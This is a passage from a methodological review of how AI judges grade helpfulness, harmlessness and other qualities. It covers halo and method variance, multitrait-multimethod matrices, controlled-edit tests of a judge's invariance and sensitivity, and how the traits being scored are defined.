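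The difference matters for helpfulness and harmlessness. If the two traits trade off with a correlation of −0.5, additive halo raises the correlation between one judge's scores for them, which reached +0.20 in the earlier example. Under Browne's model, the correlation would be −0.50 within the same judge and −0.30 across a pair of judges, so sharing a judge would make the trade-off look stronger. If the traits are unrelated, a multiplicative method effect leaves the correlations between them at zero, and an evaluator might wrongly conclude that the judge had no method variance.

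### Why the estimates fail

A model can pass the count and still give useless answers. Marsh, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Throwing Out the Bathwater but Keeping the Baby*, call the correlated-methods model the conceptual "gold standard" but a poor tool in practice. Software often fails to find a solution, or finds an impossible one with negative variances, even on data simulated to suit the model. Simpler versions are more stable, but specialists have not agreed on which to use.

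The table below illustrates part of the problem. In the first column, all the loadings are equal, as in the worked matrix, but the judges' habits correlate at 0.5. In the second, the judges have half as much method variance and share nothing except the traits.

| | Judges share habits | Judges share nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Trait share | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Method share | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Correlation between traits | 0.20 | 0.47 |
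| Correlation between judges' habits | 0.50 | 0 |
| **Reliability** | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| **Same trait, different judges** | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| **Different traits, same judge** | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| **Different traits, different judges** | 0.28 | 0.28 |

The evaluator can observe only the bottom four rows, which are the same in both cases. Adding more traits or judges of the same kind would not help, because each new correlation would repeat one already in the table. The correlated-uniqueness model would fit perfectly and give a trait share of 0.60 in both cases. The correlated-methods model can distinguish the cases only if the loadings differ from score to score, and when they differ only a little, small random variations in the data can change the estimates greatly.

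So a crossed design is necessary, as this view holds, but not sufficient. The evaluator also needs at least one method without the AI judges' habits, or an outside reason to think the judges have no habits in common.

Recent data give little support for assuming that AI judges don't share grading habits. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) gave the same answers and criteria to three low-cost AI judges and a classifier that returns only probabilities. On all seven sets of answers with graded scales, the four graders agreed with one another more than with the human labels. For the assistant replies in the HelpSteer2 dataset, average agreement was 0.66 among the graders and 0.31 with people, measured by weighted κ, which penalises larger disagreements more. They point out that noise in the human labels or a shared level of severity could also produce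 this gap, so not all of it can be taken as evidence of shared habits.

The choice of model can also decide the conclusion. Schmitt and Stults describe two analyses that applied the same technique to the same matrix from Campbell and Fiske's paper. One found five distinct traits, while the other, which included a general factor behind all the scores, found four. After comparing many such analyses, Schmitt and Stults concluded that the techniques agree when a matrix clearly passes or fails Campbell and Fiske's criteria, and tend to disagree when the evidence is mixed.

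### Testing the matrix without splitting each score

Marsh and colleagues propose returning to Campbell and Fiske's comparisons and making them more rigorous. The researcher measures each combination of trait and method with several items, such as questions about interest in biology, and gives each combination its own factor. The correlations between these factors are free of random error. The researcher then tests Campbell and Fiske's criteria as hypotheses about those correlations, using their standard errors.

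Marsh and colleagues showed this with 18,047 eighth-grade students in four countries, using five school subjects in place of methods. They measured five traits, including self-concept and achievement, in each subject. Correlations averaged 0.43 for the same trait in different subjects, 0.39 for different traits in the same subject, and 0.15 when both differed. The scores passed the third criterion, that same-trait correlations should exceed same-method ones, by only 0.04. With so many students, the standard error was small enough to show that the difference was real.

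Proponents of this view insist on treating the two sides of the matrix, traits and subjects, alike. Interest in biology is informative about both interest and biology, so it would be odd to dismiss the subject as a nuisance. Campbell and Fiske's third criterion then compares traits with subjects, and any margin in favor of the traits is an equal margin against the subjects.

The three averages also give a rough split of the variance, by an older technique closely related to generalizability theory:

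- general share = the average for different traits and different methods
- method share = the average for different traits and the same method, minus the general share
- trait share = the average for the same trait and different methods, minus the general share

The general share includes whatever the traits have in common, so the trait share is smaller than λ² and covers only what is specific to each trait. For the students, the general share is 0.15, the method (subject) share is 0.24 and the trait share is 0.28. The remaining 0.33 reflects particular combinations of trait and method, such as a student being unusually interested in biology without being unusually interested in other subjects or unusually good at biology. It can't be random error, because the correlations are free of it. The additive factor models can't detect such combinations. AI judges may well produce them, for instance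 by rewarding one system's chatty style in helpfulness scores but not in harmlessness scores.

An evaluator applying the remedy to judges would need several items for each trait, such as separate checklist questions, and would have every judge answer all of them. Marsh and colleagues got a good fit only after allowing extra correlations between items with parallel wording. A checklist used with several judges would probably need the same allowance.

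The number of systems is a harder limit. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) computed a multitrait-multimethod matrix for personality questionnaires across 25 language models, a large sample for AI evaluation. With 25 systems, the 95% interval around a correlation of 0.50 runs from about 0.13 to 0.75, so a difference of 0.04 would be too small to detect. An evaluator can get thousands of data points by analysing single answers, but answers from the same system aren't independent, and the resulting variance shares would apply to answers rather than systems.

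The remedy also does not solve the problem of habits that judges share. The two columns in the table of hypothetical judges are identical with or without random error.

### What the matrices for AI judges contain

Xiao and colleagues' matrix for summaries is the fullest early one for AI judges, and the earlier discussion used only a few of its entries. It has four traits and three methods (experts, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4), which is enough for the correlated-methods model, with 45 parameters against 78 observed quantities. But it covers only 17 systems, far too few to estimate that model, so the data support little more than averaging the correlations.

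The table below does this for Xiao and colleagues' matrix and compares it with two human ones. The job ratings come from a 1980 study by King, Hunter and Schmidt, in which five raters scored employees on four aspects of performance.

| | Students (Marsh and colleagues) | Job ratings (Schmitt and Stults) | Summaries (Xiao and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same trait, different methods | 0.43 | 0.42 | 0.62 |
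| Different traits, same method | 0.39 | 0.52 | 0.65 |
| Different traits, different methods | 0.15 | 0.29 | 0.59 |
| General share | 0.15 | 0.29 | 0.59 |
| Method share | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.06 |
| Trait share | 0.28 | 0.13 | 0.04 |
| Remainder | 0.33 | 0.35 | 0.31 |

Among the summaries, the general share is about six times the other two shares combined. Two scores agree only slightly more when they are for the same quality or from the same grader. The figures are rough because Xiao and colleagues used a rank correlation, Kendall's τ, which isn't a proportion of variance. Converting it to an ordinary correlation raises the general share to about 0.80 and leaves the method and trait shares at about 0.06 and 0.04.

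The average method share is low, at 0.06, but it hides a difference between the graders. The experts' ratings of different qualities correlated with one another at 0.52 on average, compared with 0.73 for GPT-3.5 and 0.71 for GPT-4. GPT-4's score for one quality also correlated at 0.63 on average with the experts' ratings of a different quality, which is higher than the experts' own 0.52. GPT-4's four scores seem to be versions of one good measure of overall quality. They would help someone find the system that writes the best summaries, but would mislead someone trying to improve coherence.

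The experts didn't fully separate the qualities either. Xiao and colleagues fitted a factor model to the three experts' individual ratings, with four traits and no method factors. The good fit suggests that each expert's individual halo effect was small, but the coherence and relevance factors correlated at 0.86. Xiao and colleagues suggest revisiting how the two qualities are defined or how the annotators were instructed.

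Hu, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Are LLM-based Evaluators Confusing NLG Quality Criteria?*, found the same pattern when GPT-3.5 scored summaries from the same dataset. Its scores for the four qualities correlated with one another more strongly than people's did, and some matched human ratings of a different quality better than human ratings of the intended one. The judge's written explanations may show why, since those for one quality included remarks about others. Giving the judge examples of scored summaries didn't help, as its average correlation with human ratings was 0.52 without examples, 0.37 with one and 0.49 with five.

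Some of this confusion could come from vague definitions, so Hu and colleagues collected definitions from about 300 papers and organised them into 11 aspects of quality, some contained in others. They then made 18 kinds of damaged text, each meant to lower one aspect and any broader aspect that contains it. For instance, shuffling a summary's sentences should lower its coherence but not affect its grammar. Even with clear definitions and one aspect per question, judges, including GPT-4, lowered scores for aspects that the damage should not have affected.

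A statistical model can separate traits only if it allows for more than one. The Rasch model that Cong and colleagues fitted to ratings from this dataset gives each summary a single overall quality, and the four dimensions differ only in how strictly raters score them. If a summary is fluent but gets the facts wrong, a judge that scores it high on fluency and low on consistency departs from the model's predictions on both. Some of the "hardness" that Cong and colleagues found in the AI judges' consistency scores may therefore come from the judges scoring consistency separately from the other three dimensions, which would be a good sign.

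### Five criteria that rise and fall together

In *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025) studied how judges grade general assistance rather than summaries. They used Arena-Hard Auto, a benchmark of 500 difficult user questions on which a judge compares each system's answer with a baseline system's. In a single call, each of four judges gave verdicts on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style, then an overall verdict. The instructions told them not to mix the criteria.

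The rank correlation was above 0.93 for most pairs of criteria, but safety and conciseness differed from the rest. One judge, GPT-3.5, gave no usable safety verdict in 33% of cases. Conciseness was fairly distinct, which Feuer and colleagues attribute partly to the judges ignoring it in their overall verdicts.

Feuer and colleagues also tried to predict each overall verdict from the verdicts on the five separate criteria. These left 26% of the variance unexplained for GPT-4o-mini, 45% for GPT-3.5, 52% to 61% for QwQ-32B and 71% to 90% for DeepSeek-R1-32B. They interpret the unexplained variance as judges departing from their own rubric.

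The unexplained share is a poor measure of method variance. It includes random error, which the rubric doesn't cause. The instructions also told judges to decide how much each criterion mattered for each question, and a judge that did so would give verdicts that no single equation could reproduce. DeepSeek-R1-32B, which had the worst result, also gave unreadable verdicts in 13% to 17% of cases in the main comparisons, and the software recorded these as ties. When Feuer and colleagues converted the verdicts into a ranking of systems, the criteria explained 99.8% of the variance. They attribute this to the ranking method hiding uncertainty, but averaging over 500 questions would also produce it, since most of the unexplained part would cancel.

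The correlations above 0.93 are harder to dismiss, but they come from a matrix in which AI judges are the only method. Without human ratings of the same five criteria, we cannot know how high the correlations should have been.

### Better systems may be better at everything

A defender of the judges can say that the criteria really are correlated. A capable system writes more correct, more complete and better phrased answers than a weak system does, so an accurate judge would give it high marks on all three. The systems that Feuer and colleagues compared in their main analysis ranged from OPT-125M, a tiny model from 2022, to GPT-4. Any competent grader would mark OPT-125M down on nearly every criterion, and a few systems like that can raise the correlation between criteria to nearly 1.

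Psychologists had the same argument about job ratings. In a 1978 study that Schmitt and Stults describe, Holzbach removed supervisors' overall rating of each employee from their ratings of six separate qualities. The average correlation between the qualities fell from 0.62 to 0.12. Holzbach treated the overall rating as halo, but good employees may be good at most things, in which case the procedure removes real differences along with the bias. Schmitt and Stults report that the dispute was still unresolved. Similarly, Sunkavalli calculates halo in AI judges from residuals because essays by better writers deserve higher marks on every criterion.

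A crossed design can settle part of the question. If the best systems are better at everything, a judge's helpfulness scores will correlate with both its own harmlessness scores and those of an independent grader. A halo effect specific to one judge raises only the correlations among that judge's own scores. The relevant comparison is therefore between how strongly different traits correlate when the same grader scores them and how strongly they correlate when different graders do.

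For the summaries, those averages were 0.65 and 0.59. The overlap between qualities was nearly as large when the graders were different, so the defender is mostly right about that dataset. The exception is GPT-4's correlation of 0.90 between coherence and relevance. When GPT-4 scored one of these qualities and the experts scored the other, the correlations were only 0.75 and 0.60, and general merit can't easily explain an average gap of more than 0.2. The question can't be answered from Feuer and colleagues' data, because they don't include independent graders.

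The comparison can't show what the general share is. It may be real merit, or an impression of polish that people and judges both form and let influence every rating. The evaluator can shrink this share by choosing systems of similar overall ability, or by including some that are strong on one trait and weak on the other. Helpfulness and harmlessness are well suited to this, because a system that refuses most requests is more harmless but less helpful than one trained only to be helpful.

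### One criterion per call

If halo arises because the judge sees all its ratings side by side, asking for each one in a separate call should reduce it. The best evidence for this is Sunkavalli's essay data, where separate calls cut the median halo by about half, but Hu and colleagues' results show that separate questions don't eliminate the confusion.

Feuer and colleagues tried scoring three of their criteria (correctness, conciseness and style) in separate calls. The systems' scores changed dramatically, but their ranking stayed largely the same. They conclude that scoring all the criteria in one call didn't cause the problems they found. The stable ranking is weak evidence for this, because the correlations between criteria could fall substantially without changing the ranking, especially when the systems differ so much in ability. A direct test would compare the correlations between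 criteria under both procedures.

Rao and Callison-Burch also ran their judges with the whole rubric and with one criterion at a time, on 5,003 answer-criterion pairs. Their main conclusions were the same either way, including that judges agreed with one another more than with people. Those conclusions concern accuracy and agreement, which can stay the same when halo changes. If separate calls reduce halo but judges still agree with one another more than with people, the evaluator has reduced one source of method variance but still has to account for what the judges have in common.

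Separate calls cost more, although Rao and Callison-Burch note that the cost rises much less than the number of calls. They are worth the money in a study that estimates trait and method variance, because they remove one reason for the ratings to correlate and so make the remaining correlation between traits easier to interpret.

### Perturbations as methods

A method need not be a different judge. Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Coordinates of Capability*, propose treating each way of altering a prompt as a method: rewording it, adding a persona, translating it or extending the conversation. They convert a model's outputs into points in a space, so that similar meanings lie close together, and write the observed movement between points as

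Δ observed = Δ trait + Δ method + ε

One of their nine measures, the Paraphrase Instability Score, is the average distance of a model's answers from their centre when the same question is worded in several ways. They attribute movement in the answers to the method, here translation, if the answers move a lot when the language changes but hardly at all when the wording does. They call the instability a trait of the model if every alteration moves the answers.

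The equation resembles the factor model, but the design doesn't cross traits with methods. Each alteration is used for only one trait. Five measure instability, two measure a model's position, and another measures how many viewpoints the model covers. The matrix therefore lacks the correlations that reveal method variance, those between different traits measured by the same method. Instability is also an awkward choice of trait, since Sakhawat and colleagues define it as sensitivity to the method.

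The idea would still be useful for AI judges if an evaluator measured every trait with every method. The same judge could score the same answers for helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty under each of three wordings of the grading instructions. The evaluator could then estimate how much of the variance comes from the wording. A habit the judge shows under every wording, such as a preference for long answers, would still count as trait variance, because rewording the instructions doesn't change the length of the answers.

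## The view that only controlled edits show what a judge measures

An evaluator who suspects that a judge rewards length can test this by padding an answer without adding content and seeing whether the score rises. Supporters of controlled edits argue that only such tests show what a judge measures, because only they show what causes a verdict.

Correlations leave the cause open. If a judge gives polite answers higher helpfulness scores, it may be rewarding politeness, or polite answers may also tend to be more complete. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, make this distinction for reward models:

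- naive difference = average reward of answers with a property − average reward of other answers without it
- causal effect = average of (reward of an answer with the property − reward of the same answer without it)

The naive difference also includes the effects of whatever tends to accompany the property. When Reber and colleagues estimated both quantities for several leading reward models, the naive method gave much larger effects for length and complexity. They suggest that the apparent preference for long answers may come mainly from the data used to measure it.

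Estimates of halo based on correlations are also fragile. Sunkavalli calculated halo twice for the same human essay raters and got values from 0.00 to 0.26 when the statistical model included only people, and from 0.36 to 0.59 when it also included AI judges.

### Invariance and sensitivity

In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) propose two measurements. J(x) is the judge's verdict on a text x, and J(Tx) is its verdict after an edit T.

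- Invariance, S, is the probability that J(Tx) = J(x) when the edit leaves the trait unchanged.
- Sensitivity, R, is the probability that J(Tx) ≠ J(x) when the edit changes the trait.

A good judge has both S and R near 1. Most research on judges' biases measures only S, for example by swapping the order of two answers. But R can't be inferred from a high S, because the two probabilities come from different edits. A judge that passes every answer has S = 1 and R = 0, while one that changes its verdict after any edit has S = 0 and R = 1. Chen and colleagues prove that every combination in between is possible.

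They therefore insist on reporting both numbers. The average of S and R is 0.5 for both of those useless judges, which doesn't look like a total failure. A better single number is S + R − 1, which is zero for both and measures how much more often a judge changes its verdict after a relevant edit than after an irrelevant one. But it doesn't show which kind of error a judge makes. A judge with S = 0.95 and R = 0.35 gets 0.30, and so does a judge with S = R = 0.65, although the first misses most relevant edits and the second often reacts to irrelevant ones.

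When judges give grades, the evaluator has to decide how to turn the grades into verdicts. A cut-off that lets verdicts change easily will raise R and lower S. Chen and colleagues therefore asked every judge for a grade, chose the cut-offs themselves, and compared the judges at settings where S was at least 0.90.

### Seven judges and two kinds of overclaiming

Chen and colleagues tested whether judges can tell when a scientific claim goes further than its evidence. One AI model edited each claim, a model from a second family checked the edit, and judges from other families graded the result. Some edits widened the claim's scope, for instance from one river basin to all basins. Others made the claim stronger without widening it, by deleting "may" or adding "substantially". Control edits changed only surface features, such as formatting or clause order.

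Three human annotators judged whether each edit had changed what the claim asserted. They labelled all 478 pairs without knowing which sentence was the original, and any two of them agreed 85% of the time on average. Chen and colleagues kept the pairs where the majority saw the intended effect and dropped any type of edit on which agreement fell below 75%. That left 246 of the 288 pairs meant to change the claim and 96 of the 190 controls.

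The table shows the results for seven judges, with claims from four domains.

| Judge | S | R | R for scope | R for strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.917 | 0.561 | 0.629 | 0.500 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | 0.906 | 0.447 | 0.474 | 0.423 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.968 | 0.408 | 0.474 | 0.349 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 0.958 | 0.309 | 0.405 | 0.223 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 0.906 | 0.245 | 0.362 | 0.140 |
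| GLM-4.7 Flash | 0.979 | 0.168 | 0.239 | 0.107 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.979 | 0.093 | 0.095 | 0.092 |
| **Mean** | 0.945 | 0.319 | 0.383 | 0.262 |

On average, the judges kept their verdicts after 94.5% of the irrelevant edits but changed them after only 31.9% of the relevant ones. Even the most sensitive judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, missed 44% of the relevant edits. A ranking based on S alone would have put Llama 4 Scout joint first, even though it barely responded to the content of the claims.

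Judges were also more sensitive to wider scope than to greater strength, by 0.121 on average (95% interval 0.052 to 0.189). This was true of all seven judges, although the difference for Llama 4 Scout was only 0.003. The size of the edits doesn't explain the difference, since both kinds changed a sentence's length by about 5%.

However, scope and strength may not be the best way to divide the edits. Judges detected 44.5% of strengthened quantifiers (such as "some" changed to "all") and 21.0% of deleted hedges, which fits the pattern. But they also detected 37.9% of deleted conditions, which count as strength edits, a higher rate than for two of the four types of scope edit. Chen and colleagues report that another grouping they tried afterwards explained more of the variation.

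The average S of 0.945 is probably too high. The two types of control edit that changed length failed the agreement test, so the study could not measure how judges respond to length, the habit that evaluators most often suspect. The average R may be too low for the best current judges, since the seven tested were mostly small or cheap models. Clustered grades also limited some of them. GLM-4.7 Flash's grades, for example, were concentrated on so few values that only two cut-offs were usable.

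### Labels that surface features can predict

Chen and colleagues argue that judges can miss so many changes and still do well on benchmarks because surface features can predict many of the benchmarks' labels. They trained simple classifiers on features such as length, punctuation and short strings of characters, then audited five public sets of labels. Four of the sets contain pairs of answers with one marked as better, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

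| Label set | Pairs predicted correctly from surface features |
|---|---|
| RM-Bench | 54.7% |
| RewardBench | 62.4% |
| RewardBench 2 | 62.4% |
| MT-bench (human votes) | 67.4% |

The fifth, HelpSteer2, rates answers singly.

Controlling for length can reverse a bias instead of removing it. According to Chen and colleagues, RewardBench, a benchmark for reward models, required the better answer to be no longer than the worse one, to remove the advantage of long answers. The requirement can't have held for every pair, because the better answer was longer in 40.3% of them. But always choosing the shorter answer is right 59.7% of the time, so length still predicts the label, in the opposite direction. Choosing by length came closest to chance on RM-Bench, which includes each pair in three deliberately different styles.

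On RewardBench, an evaluator should compare a judge's accuracy with 62% rather than 50%, because a classifier that can't understand the answers already reaches 62%. But the audit doesn't show that judges rely on surface features. A judge that is right on 90% of RewardBench pairs must be using something more than those features. On MT-bench, length may predict the votes because longer answers really are better.

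### Apologies and empty promises

Chen and colleagues' main study was about grading scientific claims, so its values of S and R may not carry over to helpfulness or harmlessness. The closest evidence on harmlessness comes from two other studies.

In *Safer or Luckier?*, Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025) tested 11 safety judges by putting a stock apology in front of an answer, leaving the rest unchanged and asking which version was safer. The right verdict is a tie, because any harmful content is still there. GPT-4 Turbo preferred the apologetic version by a net 97 percentage points and GPT-4o by 83. Command R Plus was almost unaffected, while Command R preferred the version without the apology by 49 points. Judges that agreed more with people weren't consistently more robust.

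The effect was smaller when the judges compared answers from different systems. Adding the apology to one system's answers moved its win rate by at most 15 percentage points, probably because the answers also differed in other ways. In a real comparison, the effect also depends on how often each system apologises. Suppose an apology adds half a point to a score, and one system apologises in 80% of its answers and another in 20%. Apologising then gives the first system an average advantage of 0.5 × (0.8 − 0.2) = 0.3 points. If both apologise equally often, neither gains an advantage. Edits can measure how much an apology adds to a score, but measuring how often each system apologises requires its real answers, so edits alone can't show how much of the variance in scores comes from the method.

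*HarmMetric Eval* tests something closer to sensitivity. It counts an answer to a dangerous request as harmful only if the content is unsafe, relevant to the request and useful for carrying it out. "Sure, here is a step-by-step guide" with nothing after it fails the last condition. A judging prompt from the benchmark JailbreakBench includes an instruction to classify such empty promises as safe, but GPT-4o, using that prompt, gave them an average harm score of 0.961 out of 1. In one case it gave 1.0 to an empty promise to explain how to steal a neighbour's puppy and 0.667 to an answer that described actual methods.

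Better instructions helped only partly. *HarmMetric Eval* gives a judge one point when it scores all the harmful answers to a request above the empty promise, and half a point for a tie. With a prompt that spelled out the three conditions, GPT-4o averaged 0.679. A simple measure of word overlap with a sample harmful answer averaged 0.976, presumably because an empty promise contains few of the sample's words. Fine-tuning a small model on 300 examples raised its score to 0.967, so training can correct the fault. Without such training, a judge of this kind partly measures how willing a system sounds, so a system that agrees to dangerous requests but gives no usable help will look more harmful than it is.

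### One edit for each trait

Neither of these studies asked judges to score helpfulness as well, so they can't show whether one trait affects the score for the other. A small experiment could. Suppose a user asks how to bake bread, and the answer lists six steps, one of which is to let the dough rise. The evaluator makes two edited versions:

- The first leaves out the rising step. The loaf will fail, so the answer is less helpful, but it is no more harmful than before.
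- The second keeps every step and adds "Even you should be able to manage this." The recipe works as well as before, but the answer now demeans the user.

The judge scores all three versions for both traits, in separate calls, and the evaluator subtracts the original's scores from those of the edited versions. If each edit really lowers only its own trait, by 2 points, an ideal judge's score for that trait would fall by 2 and its score for the other would not change. A judge with a halo effect might base each score 80% on the intended trait and 20% on the other.

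| Edit | Ideal judge: helpfulness | Ideal judge: harmlessness | Judge with halo: helpfulness | Judge with halo: harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Needed step removed | −2.0 | 0 | −1.6 | −0.4 |
| Demeaning remark added | 0 | −2.0 | −0.4 | −1.6 |

Each judge has its own two-by-two table. The diagonal entries (top left and bottom right) show sensitivity to the intended trait, and the off-diagonal entries show halo. The second judge lowered its harmlessness score by 0.4 because a baking step was missing. Dividing 0.4 by 1.6 gives 0.25, the ratio of the two weights (20% to 80%).

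This method avoids the main difficulty with correlations, which is that better systems may really be both more helpful and more harmless. That can't explain the 0.4, because both versions come from the same answer. A judge's general severity also cancels out in the subtraction. The signed changes show the direction of any response, whereas by R, a judge would count as sensitive even if it raised its helpfulness score when the step disappeared.

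A halo effect can also come from something other than the two traits, such as length or polish. To detect this, the evaluator needs a third edit that changes the suspected feature but neither trait. If padding an answer raises both scores, the judge has the kind of method effect that factor models try to estimate, and the edit reveals it even when every other judge has the same effect. Length can also distort the results in the table, because removing a step shortens the answer, and a judge that scores longer answers higher would lower both scores for that reason alone. Replacing the step with a pointless sentence of the same length avoids this problem.

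Hu and colleagues provide a larger table of this kind, based on texts they damaged. In one edit, GPT-4 changed facts so that a summary contradicted its source but stayed grammatical. GPT-3.5 lowered the summary's score for consistency with the source by 3.68 points, as it should have, but it also lowered the grammar score by 2.78. Spelling mistakes lowered the grammar score by 3.65 but affected other scores much less, lowering the one for avoiding invented facts by 0.48. Telling the judge to consider only the stated criterion helped slightly and inconsistently.

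The diagonal can fail as well. Deleting a sentence lowered GPT-3.5's score for informativeness by only 0.11. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) found the same weakness in eight judge designs that checked clinical notes. When the flaw was added or altered text, the judges scored the flawed note below its intact version 79% to 94% of the time. When the flaw was a missing fact, they did so only 50% to 63% of the time, and chance is 50%. In *Models Verify Sufficiency, Not Validity* (2026), judges passed 78% to 99% of worked solutions from which the researchers had deleted a required step. Passing them is partly defensible, since the judges were asked only whether the answer followed.

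A judge might therefore barely react to the missing baking step, in which case its harmlessness score would also stay the same. This would not be evidence against halo, because a flaw the judge hasn't detected can't influence any of its scores. An off-diagonal zero is informative only if the diagonal entry in the same row shows a change. The evaluator could make the step wrong instead of deleting it, or have the judge list what the answer needs and check each item, a method that improved detection for Fox and colleagues.

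Low sensitivity can also mean that the judge lacked the evidence it needed. Ghafouri (2026), in *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, planted errors in the work of AI agents that handle patient records. For errors that left the final answer unchanged, judges that saw only that answer flagged faulty runs no more often than correct ones, and they flagged 56% of the correct runs. When they also saw the agent's actions and the data it had retrieved, their flagging rate was 81 percentage points higher for faulty runs than for correct ones.

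### Edits that change too much

The method assumes that an edit changes only one thing, which is hard to achieve. Chen and colleagues' editing model padded sentences with phrases such as "as is well known", which add a claim. In 67.4% of a first batch of 46 padded or elaborated sentences, most annotators thought the claim had changed. Rewriting the model's instructions three times didn't solve the problem, but an automatic filter for such phrases reduced the figure to 10.9%. Fox and colleagues tried 126 times to remove a fact completely from clinical notes, and only 71 attempts passed their checks. The others failed mostly because the fact remained elsewhere or the note no longer read naturally.

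Faulty edits can make a judge look worse than it is. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026) had a small model write pairs of health answers, with one answer meant to satisfy a criterion and the other to violate it. Another small model, Qwen2.5-7B, judged them and reversed its verdict in only 37.7% of 493 pairs. Bagaria and colleagues checked the pairs by reading them but acknowledge that some answers may not have followed the instructions.

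Using AI to check the edits only partly solves the problem. In *Decodability Is Not Validity* (2026), two AI checkers together rejected 84% of the edits that human labelers had marked as failed. But one of them alone accepted 58% to 68% of edits in which the researchers had deliberately made an opinion stronger or weaker. Chen and colleagues' checking model detected only 8.8% of their strength edits. An evaluator who let such a model choose the test items would keep mostly changes that are easy for models to detect, and would overestimate R.

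Reber and colleagues correct for unwanted changes by rewriting each text twice. In one case, they tested whether starting a film review with a vowel affected a reward model's score, which it shouldn't. They added typos to the reviews that started with a vowel. When GPT-4o rewrote one of these reviews to start with a consonant, it also fixed the typos, and the reward rose from −7.6 to −5.6. Comparing only the original and this rewrite would attribute the 2-point rise to the first letter. GPT-4o then rewrote the new version to start with a vowel again. The typos stayed fixed and the reward stayed at −5.6, so comparing the two rewrites correctly showed no effect from the first letter.

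For the bread recipe, a model would add the demeaning remark and then remove it, and the evaluator would compare the two rewrites. The correction works if the model makes similar incidental changes in both directions, and if those changes affect the score in the same way with or without the remark. It is less suitable for the missing step, because the model would have to reinvent the step.

### Who decides whether the trait changed

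People still have to decide which edits change the trait. If another AI model decided, a blind spot that it shared with the judge would go undetected. But Chen and colleagues' annotators, who agreed on every formatting edit, agreed on only 40% of the edits meant to make a description more precise without changing the claim. One annotator often thought that the extra precision changed the claim, and the other two almost never did. Excluding the disputed edits is reasonable, but S and R then describe only the cases that people find clear.

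Readers could disagree about the demeaning remark in the same way. Some would take it as a joke. Others might say it also makes the answer less helpful, because an insulted user may stop reading. If they are right, the 0.4-point drop in the helpfulness score is a correct response to the edit, not halo. The table would look the same either way, so the evaluator has to decide what helpfulness includes before interpreting it.

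## The view that helpfulness and harmlessness must be defined first

Some researchers would define each trait before collecting any scores. They argue that whether variance counts as trait or method variance depends on how the trait is defined. If two judges disagree, one may be inaccurate, or both may be accurately measuring different things under the same name.

### From a broad idea to a score

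Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, make this argument with a framework from political science. Abigail Jacobs, who had earlier written on measurement with Hanna Wallach, is one of the authors. The framework has four levels:

1. The background concept is everything people mean by a word such as "harmless".
2. The systematized concept is an explicit definition that ties the word to things someone can observe.
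3. The instruments are the annotation guidelines, judge prompts and scoring rules.
4. The measurements are the scores.

Their main example is text that demeans social groups. They choose specific groups, then list patterns of language to count, such as comparing a group to an animal or a disease. Disabled people might object that the list doesn't include calling them "inspirational". People can join that dispute about the definition without knowing anything about the software. Whether a judge counts the patterns correctly is a separate dispute about the instrument.

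According to Wallach and colleagues, AI researchers often go straight from a broad concept to a measurement instrument without first defining the concept precisely. Low agreement between two instruments is then hard to interpret, because it may come from different definitions, faults in the instruments, or both. When the instruments share a definition, disagreement points to a fault in one of them.

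Judges that apply their definitions perfectly can still disagree if the definitions differ. Suppose one judge defines harm as dangerous information, and another defines it as dangerous information plus rudeness. If the two parts vary equally and independently, the judges' scores correlate at 1/√2 ≈ 0.71. By the first judge's definition, the half of the second judge's variance that comes from rudeness is method variance.

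People also disagree about what is harmful. In *PluriHarms* (2026), 100 people rated the harmfulness of 150 prompts according to their own values, and they disagreed most about prompts of intermediate to high harm. In *Between Rigor and Reality*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) interviewed five developers of safety benchmarks. Some saw low agreement between raters as a problem to solve, and one of them had held repeated training sessions for clinical experts who struggled to agree on what counts as harm. Others thought low agreement reflected real differences of opinion about safety.

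### Three judges and the wrong question

In June 2026, Carson Rodrigues posted a preprint reporting that AI agents in a team made more false statements when each could read everything the others wrote. Rodrigues has since withdrawn that claim. *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations* (Rodrigues, 2026) explains what probably went wrong, using saved outputs from a later, unpublished version of the experiment.

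Three agents planned a trip, and one of them, the booking agent, had instructions with the wrong destination. A judge received six true facts and listed every fact that an agent's output contradicted. With full sharing, the rate of contradictions rose from 0.289 to 0.554. But the judge also counted an agent that mentioned the wrong city without asserting it, when it pointed out that the booking record named Lisbon and the task named Barcelona.

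Rodrigues then gave 1,832 outputs to three judges from three companies. For each fact, they decided whether the output asserted a wrong value, attributed one to another source, gave the right value or left the fact out. The rate of mentions is the sum of the first two:

| Share of facts with a wrong value | No sharing | Full sharing | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asserted | 0.125 | 0.104 | −0.021 |
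| Attributed to another source | 0.148 | 0.369 | +0.220 |
| **Mentioned at all** | 0.273 | 0.473 | +0.200 |

These figures use the majority label from the three judges. When the judges counted mentions, about three-quarters of the original effect was reproduced, although the share ranged from 48% to 76% for single judges. When they counted assertions, the effect disappeared (95% interval −0.046 to +0.004). The judges agreed with one another almost equally on both questions (κ = 0.775 for mentions and 0.763 for assertions), so their agreement could not have shown which question was the right one.

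With stronger agents, the choice of definition reversed the conclusion. When Claude Opus 5.5 both ran the agents and judged them, full sharing cut the rate of wrong assertions from 0.156 to 0.018 but raised the rate of mentions from 0.345 to 0.573.

No person has checked these labels yet. The main comparison rests on only ten trials with full sharing, and agents were told to flag discrepancies, which encouraged them to mention wrong values. A harmlessness judge could easily make the same mistake. If told to penalise slurs, it may mark down an answer that quotes one to explain why it is offensive.

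### Whether they are two traits

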